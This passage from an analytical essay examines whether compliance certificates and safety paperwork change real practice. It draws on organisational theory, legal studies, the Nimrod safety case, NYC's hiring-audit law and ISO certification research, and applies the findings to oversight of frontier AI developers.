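- Paperwork alone earns B − S − q(B + L).

Paperwork therefore pays when R − S > q(B + L), that is, when the money it saves exceeds the expected loss from exposure. If R is $10 million, S is $2 million, B is $15 million and L is $5 million, paperwork saves $8 million and puts $20 million at risk, so it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 8/20, or 40%.

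| Case | Real implementation | Paperwork alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of exposure | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 |
| 50% chance of exposure | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 − 0.5 × 20 = 3 |
| 30% chance, and the real controls also bring the company a benefit of 3 | 15 − 10 + 3 = 8 | 15 − 2 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 |

The benefit in the last row might come from access controls that also prevent expensive mistakes. This benefit lowers the break-even chance of exposure from 40% to 25%, so a company that finds its controls useful needs much less policing.

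Fines have to be very large when exposure is rare. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, L must exceed 145 to deter a company from saving 8 by doing only the paperwork. A certificate of low value can attract only companies that intend to fake compliance. If B is 8 and the chance of exposure is 30%, a company loses 2 by implementing the practices but gains 2.1 by doing only the paperwork.

Software that drafts policies and collects evidence can reduce S, though it may also reduce R. In 2026, critics accused Delve, a compliance software start-up, of producing audit reports that its customers had not earned. Delve denied this and said independent auditors issue the reports. If the accusation is true, a customer could have paid for S while believing it had paid for R. Delve's reply would answer the accusation only if those auditors checked the evidence themselves.

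### Structures adopted for legitimacy

A gap between policy and practice can open without deliberate calculation. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes, from its daily work. They argue that organisations adopt many of these structures because society regards them as proper. Having the expected structures makes an organisation look responsible and attracts support, whether or not the structures do anything, while lacking them makes it look negligent.

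Their example from safety is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs the signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. They also mention econometric analyses, which reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show that they acted prudently.

Meyer and Rowan expect an organisation to have trouble working with a structure it has adopted, because general rules often suit particular cases badly and rules from different outside bodies can conflict. Strict enforcement would expose these problems, so managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and collect little information about results. In their example, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

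Inspection threatens this arrangement, so the organisation keeps it light and ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan also expect outsiders to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments often accept credentials at face value, because a close inspection would openly show distrust and might reveal problems they would then have to deal with.

The pressure to do this depends on how easily outsiders can judge what the organisation produces. A customer can inspect a car and discredit it, but can hardly do the same with a high-school graduate. A frontier developer produces both kinds of output. Programmers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but nobody can observe the attacks that a safeguard prevented. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, the company is likely to manage its model's coding ability tightly and its safety procedures loosely.

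That is a prediction, and their article supports it with theory and illustrative examples. They propose ways to test their claims but don't test them, and they take no position on whether loosely connected structures harm society overall.

### Rules that staff follow without effect

Inspection does not fix every kind of decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that demands for accountability and transparency increasingly push organisations to follow their own policies. This narrows the gap between policy and practice but can leave the gap between means and ends, as in the kitchen that kept its temperature log faithfully.

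A developer could be in the same position if it runs a weapons trial before every release but with only 20 people per group. An auditor would find a complete set of reports, although trials that small could easily miss a dangerous gain.

Such a developer may even have spent more than R on its trials. Raising the chance of exposure would not change its behaviour, because it has nothing to hide and probably believes that its trials work. Stricter auditing can therefore lead companies that ignored a rule to follow it to no effect, which costs more and leaves the public no safer. Such gaps are most likely where people can't easily tell which practices cause which results, as in much AI safety work.

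### Why effort moves to what the auditor can measure

Suppose a developer's safety staff have two tasks: documenting known risks and searching for unknown ones. An auditor can count documents, but can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a lazy one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that rewarding only the task managers can measure can lead workers to neglect the other.

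Let d be the hours spent on documents and s the hours spent searching. Staff receive a fixed wage w plus a bonus a for each hour's worth of documents, and the personal cost of working depends only on total hours, C(d + s). Their gain is then:

w + a·d − C(d + s)

If staff move an hour from searching to documents, their total hours and effort stay the same, but their pay rises by the bonus, *a*. However small *a* is, staff who care only about this gain will stop searching altogether. With no bonus, they gain nothing by favouring either task and are willing to divide their hours as the manager asks.

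This explains why a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when one task can be measured well, provided that staff will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time.

Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the tests. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Piece rates in a factory can have a similar effect, since workers may sacrifice quality or neglect the machines to produce more.

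The strong result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If writing up a known risk leads a researcher to think of an unknown one, rewarding documentation could help the search for unknown risks. Many safety researchers also care about more than their bonuses. But a certificate or a public score puts the same pressure on a whole company, whose managers decide how many people work on each task. SaferAI gave nine of twelve frameworks a zero for looking for unknown risks before release. That is consistent with this account, but also with the simpler explanation that nobody yet knows how to do such a search well.

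### Making work auditable

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing spread rapidly into new parts of public and private life, and argues that audits can change the work itself as well as how staff divide their time. Auditors can't inspect all of an organisation's work, so they often examine its system for controlling that work. The organisation creates procedures, indicators and records for them to examine, and gradually favours work that produces these.

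When a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, a fixed set of 500 questions produces a score that an auditor can recalculate and compare with last year's. If an expert instead spends two weeks following hunches, the result is a set of notes that would differ from another expert's. A company that wants to be easy to audit will favour the questions, even if the expert finds more. After a few years, its staff may understand "evaluation" to mean running the questions, so nobody will notice what the questions miss.

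Power (2000) looks back at the book in the essay *The audit society* and concedes that many of its claims need more empirical support, including the claim that auditing has also grown outside Britain. Some of the changes that make an organization easier to audit are also desirable. For example, a laboratory that starts recording who can access its model weights has probably made the weights safer.

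### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Unlike the developer in the cost model, who saves money by skipping the work, these three organisations spent four years on it.

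Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case missed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, according to extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified those risks and prevented the loss.

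Haddon-Cave traced the failure of the Nimrod safety case to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. With its conclusion already assumed, the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in the words quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

The assumption also determined how people did the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that Haddon-Cave described the exercise as "archaeological". The team searched for design data and other historical documents that would show the aircraft was safe, when they should have analysed it afresh and looked for gaps. Such a search tends to succeed, because an old aircraft has plenty of documents and most of its parts do work. The Ministry and QinetiQ failed to ask what Haddon-Cave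 called "intelligent questions".

Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but weaker than it sounds. By the same arithmetic that applies to a model's refusals, 10,000 flights without a catastrophic fire would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. Even that limit holds only while the aircraft and its use stay the same, and aircraft age. AI developers have far shorter records and change their products more often, so a record without failures should count for less in their case.

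Haddon-Cave wrote after the crash, when everyone knew which hazard mattered, and hindsight can make an omission look more obvious than it was. This objection applies less to his account of the team's method, because setting out to confirm that an aircraft is safe is a poor method even if the aircraft never crashes. He also found problems in other Ministry of Defence safety cases, so the Nimrod team was not unusually careless.

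The safety case was box-ticking by the earlier test, because safety would hardly have suffered without it, and it may have done harm. In a 2013 speech, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the project produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not". That paperwork gave officials who might have worried about an unexamined aircraft a reason to stop worrying.

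The EU Code's report on each model resembles a safety case because the developer must explain why the risk is acceptable. If staff begin writing it after managers have announced the release date, they will face similar pressure to collect whatever evidence supports releasing the model.

### When judges accept the symbol as compliance

Formalities survive more easily if the people who enforce the law accept them. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied this in American employment law. The civil rights statutes prohibit discrimination but do not explicitly require any particular office or procedure. Employers responded to the uncertainty by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Managers and lawyers came to regard these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too.

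Edelman and colleagues use the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which organisations help determine what the laws that regulate them mean in practice. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of compliance structures that an employer had not discriminated.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' deference to employers' compliance structures related to case outcomes. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as relevant evidence without examining, even briefly, whether it was adequate. By this narrow definition, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of trial-court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, deference rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

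Each structure to which a judge deferred went with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee won at least part of the case. For an employee who would otherwise have a 43% chance, the average in the sample, that means a chance of about 20%:

- Odds without deference: 0.43 / 0.57 ≈ 0.75
- Odds with deference to one structure: 0.75 × e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.25
- Chance of winning: 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%

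Employees did almost as badly when a judge deferred to a structure as when a judge examined it and found it adequate. Employers therefore gained nearly the same legal benefit from a structure the judge had not examined as from one the judge had found adequate.

In a 1986 case, Mississippi Power & Light defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against employing relatives, since her husband also worked there. The court checked that defense against the company's past practice and the policy's wording. It ruled for her after finding that the company had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken the policy's exact terms.

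Judges might decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards, which would produce the same correlation. Krieger and colleagues tested for this and found that the link remained when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in rulings where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. It was also stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. These checks make it less likely that judges were deliberately using the policy as an excuse. But judges did not defer at random, and they may have deferred more often in cases that were weak in ways the study could not measure.

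AI law gives companies similar opportunities to define compliance, through terms such as "best practice" in the EU Code and "generally accepted" auditing standards in Illinois. After an accident, a developer could show a court its framework, certificate and crosswalk. A judge who checked only whether these documents existed would be making the inference that Edelman and colleagues describe.

### New York City's hiring law

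New York City's Local Law 144 is an early example of compulsory AI auditing. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

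The figures don't establish whether most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the score.

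A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the law, is waiting for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. American regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, below the threshold. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that ratio but not to improve it, and rejected applicants could then use it in a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit can cost much more.

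Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools might really be fair, or employers with worse ratios might have decided that the law didn't apply to them. We can't tell which from the published reports alone, and for the same reason we can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. The evidence also doesn't establish that the audits are box-ticking.

Later reviews found enforcement weak. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller also found faults in how the department received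 complaints and reviewed bias audits, and that the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department caught about 6% of them. In the cost model, a 6% chance of being caught gives companies a strong incentive to do only the paperwork or to stay silent.

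DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises clients not to assume that an existing or vendor-supplied bias audit complies, because the department's earlier reviews may have missed defects. The Comptroller's audit may therefore have made an empty bias audit riskier for employers, even before the department changes how it works.

### How a formality can become real

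The theory that explains empty structures also suggests how they might come to shape actual work. Meyer and Rowan write that people who publicly commit themselves to a structure are also committed to "making things work out backstage". Staff who have told customers that every release gets a safety review may feel obliged to hold one. Good faith lets managers avoid inspecting the work, but it can also lead employees to do their best without inspection.

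Formal adoption also puts people in place, because a company that wants only a certificate may still have to hire somebody to write the documents. That person learns how the risks arise, belongs to a profession with its own standards, and has a career interest in making the job matter. In the cost model, the salary is already part of S. If the employee finds uses for the controls worth 3, or cuts the cost of real implementation by 3, the company in the example is better off implementing the controls for real, even though the chance of exposure is still 30%.

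Public promises give outsiders something to demand. When California made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, it built on the first voluntary ones, which a sceptic could have called publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI responded with separate legal documents, so the outcome only partly matched what an optimist would predict.

Whether a compliance structure is effective also depends on what it contains. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite gives a partial answer. It found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities, while agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women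 and minorities in management.

All of these can begin as an office, a policy and a set of forms. The agreements also committed the employer to a number and a date, and gave an outside agency the right to ask about them. A frontier framework that requires safeguards at a gain of 15 points gives a new safety officer, or a regulator, a similar basis for objecting to a release. If the framework only requires "appropriate" safeguards, the officer has to argue about what "appropriate" means.

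## What studies of ISO certification found

Companies have held certificates to ISO management standards for decades, so researchers can check whether adopting such a standard usually changes anything. Certificates that depend on outside audits have often been associated with modest improvements, and the best evidence for this comes from data on workplace injuries. The American chemical industry's main voluntary programme had no outside checks in its early years, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

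### Careful firms and firms that become careful

If certified factories have half as many injuries as other factories, careful factories may be more likely to seek a certificate (a selection effect), or the work of getting and keeping it may make factories safer (a treatment effect). Either way, the certificate helps a customer choose a safer supplier. But a government considering compulsory certification needs to know the treatment effect, since forcing a careless factory to get certified won't give it the habits of the factories that volunteered.

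These invented figures show how the answer depends on the comparison:

| Yearly injuries per 100 workers | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 6 | 4 |
| Uncertified factories that started out similar | 6 | 5 |
| All uncertified factories | 9 | 8 |

After certification, the certified factories had 50% fewer injuries than the uncertified ones (4 against 8), but they were already safer at the start. They also had 33% fewer than before (4 against 6), but injuries fell everywhere, perhaps because machines improved. Injuries at the similar factories fell from 6 to 5 without a certificate, so the certified ones would probably have reached 5 as well. They reached 4, so the best estimate is that certification reduced injuries by 20%.

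In matching, researchers pair each certified factory with an uncertified one of the same size, industry and injury record. When there are many characteristics, they often estimate each factory's probability of seeking a certificate, known as its propensity score, and pair factories with similar scores. Difference-in-differences means subtracting one group's change over time from the other's.

Both methods can fail if something unrecorded changes at the same time. For example, a new director who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the old machines in the same year. The effect of the new machines would then be mistaken for an effect of the certificate. Random assignment, which the Gujarat experiment used for auditors, would avoid this problem, but the companies in the certification studies below all chose for themselves whether to seek certification.

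### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a certifiable standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures rather than results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ten certification bodies supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA's *The Future in Focus*. The injury figures come from a survey sent to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, which private employers must answer by law.

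Sites with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that each additional case of injury or illness made a site 21% less likely to adopt the standard in the following two years, or 36% less likely if the case was serious enough to keep someone off work. After matching the sites and comparing their changes over time, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification itself reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

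Bureau Veritas, which sells these certificates, goes too far when it writes that the research "eliminates all doubt" about their value. Matching can't rule out other causes, such as a new director who brings in new machines. Employers also report their own injuries. A certified company might record them more carefully, which would hide part of the benefit, or feel more pressure to leave some out, which would exaggerate it. Still, the government collected the injury figures for its own purposes, and a fall of a fifth is hard to reconcile with the idea that certification is only paperwork.

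Evidence from Ontario suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of firm. Macpherson et al. studied the Certificate of Recognition, a safety management certification, between 2009 and 2020. They compared changes over time in 346 certified firms with changes in 310 similar firms. Injuries that required time off work fell by 28% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% range of 16% to 37%. High-impact injuries fell by 20%, but injuries without lost time didn't fall. One possible reason is that certified firms gave injured workers light duties sooner, which would keep a case out of the lost-time count without preventing the injury. The benefit was confined to construction and strongest in larger firms, and Macpherson et al. warn that unmeasured selection may account for part of it.

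A newer Ontario programme had nearly the opposite pattern. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 1,680 participating firms with matched firms that never joined. Participants complete safety topics from a list, show that they have put them into practice, and receive a badge and a rebate on their insurance premiums. Lost-time injuries fell by 17% in manufacturing, and by 27% in the fourth year for the manufacturers that joined earliest. Construction firms had no significant reduction. The industries that benefited differed between the two programmes, even though both were in the same province and were studied by overlapping research teams using similar methods. These results therefore give little basis for predicting the effect in an industry that nobody has studied.

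The successor standard, ISO 45001, has less evidence behind it. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 pairs of Korean manufacturing workplaces, one certified and one not. The workplaces in each pair had a similar number of employees and matched on whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean certificate. Safety representatives at certified workplaces gave higher ratings to management's commitment (4.36 against 4.18 out of 5) and workers' participation (4.32 against 4.16). The numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly.

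The certified workplaces had better scores without a clear drop in accidents, but this doesn't prove decoupling. They reported an average of 0.24 injuries each, 27% fewer than the 0.33 at the others. In a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a benefit as large as the American one. And because the single survey has no figures from before certification, it can't be used to tell whether certification made workplaces safer or safer workplaces were more likely to get certified.

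The certified workplaces averaged 0.026 deaths and the others 0.003. Across 652 workplaces, those averages equal about 17 deaths and 2 deaths. Deaths are so rare that one workplace can greatly change the average. A single certified workplace with about 15 deaths would produce the margin of error that Joo and Baek publish, so one disaster or one typing error probably accounts for nearly the whole difference.

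### Quality management

ISO 9001, the quality standard, requires companies to standardise and document their work, and critics feared that this would make jobs more monotonous and hurried. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study what happened to workers after their employer adopted the standard. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total pay and average earnings.

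Injury rates fell slightly at the companies with ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not. Rising pay might be part of the reason, because it increases compensation for lost wages. The standard did little to improve workers' safety, but it did not harm it as critics had feared.

The main doubt about the gains in sales and jobs is whether certification caused them. Customers often require an ISO 9001 certificate, so a company that expects a large new contract has a reason to get certified just before it grows. A matched company with the same past sales but no such contract coming would grow more slowly, even if the standard had no effect on how either company worked.

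### Pollution

Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, have produced the most disagreement. Among the favourable ones, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed over 3,000 American facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. It calls ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because the standard's monitoring and penalties are weak, but it found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash's companion article (2005), on nearly 3,700 facilities, concluded that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without the certificate.

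Both articles account for each facility's past record and try to correct for the fact that facilities chose whether to seek certification. This correction usually needs a factor that makes a facility more likely to seek a certificate but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution, and no statistical test can fully confirm the second condition. The facilities also had legal limits on their emissions and a regulator to enforce them, so the result shows what certification can add to regulation but is weak evidence of what it would do in place of regulation.

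Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed the wider literature. They started with 2,796 articles and kept the 94 that met their standards for relevance and method. A count of the results looks encouraging for most outcomes:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental law | 14 | 14 |
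| Use of energy and other resources | 13 | 12 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 9 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Water pollution | 6 | 2 |

Most of these studies relied on people's impressions, though. Of the 94 articles, 81% measured environmental impact by perception, and only 14% used a database such as the American government's inventory of toxic releases. Among the articles that say who answered, about three-quarters include environmental managers, who often run the system they are judging. Only 17% of the articles deal with the risk that people give flattering answers, and fewer than one in ten followed companies over time. Counting studies also gives a small questionnaire the same weight as an analysis of 3,000 facilities. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) raise the same concern about workplace safety in *OHSAS 18001 certification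 and work accidents*, and prefer accident data from third parties to companies' own reports.

Interviews can get closer to daily practice when researchers don't speak only to managers. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations and found a gap between what managers said about the standard and how people behaved. According to the later review, he observed some improvement in environmental management and staff training, but no substantial change in employees' awareness, and managers in some organisations weren't committed to the system. Nine cases are too few to show how common this gap is, and without a comparison group, the study can't show whether these organisations would have done worse without the standard. Of the 94 articles Boiral and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported superficial or symbolic adoption.

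An average over all certified plants hides this variation. If half of them cut their emissions by 20% and the other half only file the documents, the average cut is 10%, which may be too small for a study to distinguish from chance. Boiral and colleagues list Aravind and Christmann's 2011 study among six that found no significant effect on air emissions. But that study did find a relationship between how well certified plants had implemented the standard and their environmental performance.

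This is consistent with the standard working for plants that take it seriously, but selection could produce the same pattern. A well-run plant will probably implement a standard well and also pollute less, with or without the certificate. Customers can't use the certificate to tell plants that take the standard seriously from those that don't, because both hold it.

Pressure from customers may help decide which kind a plant becomes. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and the penalties they expected from customers. In the previous section's cost model, monitoring corresponds to the chance of exposure, and the expected penalties correspond to the loss that follows.

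### Responsible Care

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling and people still remembered the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

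In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. For each facility, the researchers added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that industry.

Selection ran in the opposite direction to that in the injury study. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier lines of business. Large and well-known firms also joined more often. King and Lenox measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Well-known polluters have the most to gain from membership, particularly if nobody checks whether they meet its requirements.

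Joining did not help members catch up. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful, because the industry's total emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox told his university's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

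The stronger claim, that membership made firms worse, is less certain. Members' emissions improved more slowly than those of comparable firms in the basic analysis, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself. That stricter comparison could estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. The programme's codes covered accidents and emergency planning as well as toxic emissions, but King and Lenox did not use accidents as a measure because they were too rare to reveal much about a firm.

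Outside audits, which ISO 14001 requires and Responsible Care then lacked, may explain why this study found worse results than the favourable studies of ISO 14001. The comparison is only suggestive, since it involves different industries, years and measures, and several other studies of ISO 14001 found no benefit. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

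The first frontier safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care program. In both cases, companies under public pressure promised to have a process, chose their own thresholds and reported on their own progress. King and Lenox's results give no reason to expect that such promises will improve the weakest companies, or that only careful companies will make them.

### Information security

Evidence on security against hackers should be a better guide to AI than evidence on factory injuries, because attackers adapt to the defences they meet. But matched studies that count break-ins before and after certification are hard to find for either ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme that certifies basic technical protections.

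One reason is that a break-in, unlike a broken arm, can go unnoticed. A company that monitors its systems more closely to get a certificate will discover more break-ins, so it could appear less secure while becoming more secure. Insurance claims would be a better measure, since a company usually notices a loss large enough to claim for. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the certificate from the habits of companies that volunteer for one. Cyber Essentials should be easier to study than ISO/IEC 27001, because its holders all have to meet the same short list of technical requirements, whereas two ISO/IEC 27001 holders may operate different controls.

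### What carries over to AI

The injury studies are encouraging for one part of AI safety. A company that uses AI to answer customers or sort job applications has thousands of chances a week to notice a wrong answer, a leak of personal data or an unfair rejection. If ISO/IEC 42001 makes the company record these mistakes, look for causes and check that the remedy worked, a benefit like the 20% in the OHSAS study is plausible. The Ontario results suggest that the benefit could also be zero in some industries.

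The comparison is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because companies improve a management system by learning from its failures. A factory with ten injuries a year can see within a year or two whether a new procedure is working. A frontier developer that has never caused a catastrophe cannot tell from that record whether its safeguards are excellent or it has been lucky.

Researchers would have the same difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs roughly this many years of observation in each group:

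7.84 × (r + s) / (r − s)²

Here r is the yearly number of harmful events per organisation without certification, s is the number with it, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two percentages. Suppose certification prevents a fifth of all harm.

- For factories with 10 injuries a year, r is 10 and s is 8. Each group needs 7.84 × 18 / 4, or about 35 factory-years, which 35 factories can supply in one year.
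- For developers that cause one catastrophe per century, r is 0.01 and s is 0.008. Each group needs 7.84 × 0.018 / 0.000004, or about 35,000 developer-years.

Even with 15 frontier developers, the most that the chairs of the EU Code assumed, filling both groups would take about 4,700 years. The formula assumes independent events at a steady rate, and real studies need more data than it implies. So no study will be able to show that certification reduces catastrophes, and the lack of such proof is no evidence against it.

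One way around this is to measure small, frequent incidents instead, but there is little evidence that large ones follow the same trend. In the study by Macpherson et al., lost-time injuries fell by 28% while injuries without lost time in the same firms did not change. If trends can differ this much between two kinds of ordinary injury, a fall in a chatbot's wrong answers is very weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

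Research on industries with a risk of disaster tends to rely on opinions. *A study on the impact of management system certification on safety management* surveyed 1,566 workers at eight chemical companies in Kerala, India, all of which were at risk of a major accident. Workers' views of safety management differed between companies with OHSAS 18001, ISO 9001 and no certificate. The survey measured perceptions and self-reported behaviour, not accidents. With only eight companies, the differences could easily be due to their managers rather than their certificates.

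Nuclear power is a more hopeful case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees's judgement comes from a case study, so it can't separate the institute's effect from the regulator's. Frontier AI also has few companies and a potential for disaster, but its developers are racing each other, while regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear operators. And no regulator in Illinois or California can shut down a model the way the nuclear regulator could shut down a plant.

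### When the hazard is new

The Ontario programme that Sivaraj and colleagues studied began in November 2019, a few months before COVID-19 reached the province. Its designers had not planned for a pandemic, though they added topics on it in 2020. The programme is therefore a test of how a safety management system performs against a hazard it was not built for. The table shows lost-time injuries at participating firms relative to similar firms, with 95% ranges in brackets.

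| Firms that joined | All claims | Without COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to March 2020 | 3% more (10% fewer to 17% more) | 9% fewer (0% to 16% fewer) |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 11% fewer (24% fewer to 3% more) | 11% fewer (2% to 18% fewer) |

With COVID-19 claims included, neither group had a statistically significant reduction in claims. In their first year, the earliest firms had 23% more claims than their comparison group, a borderline significant result. With COVID-19 excluded, both groups had about 10% fewer injuries. The programme seems to have helped prevent falls, cuts and strains, but there is no sign that it helped prevent COVID-19.

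Sivaraj and colleagues had good reason to report the figures without COVID-19, because they wanted to know whether the programme did what it was designed to do. An AI safety assessor can't set a new hazard aside, because each generation of models may bring an ability that the last one lacked, and the assessor most needs to know about that ability.

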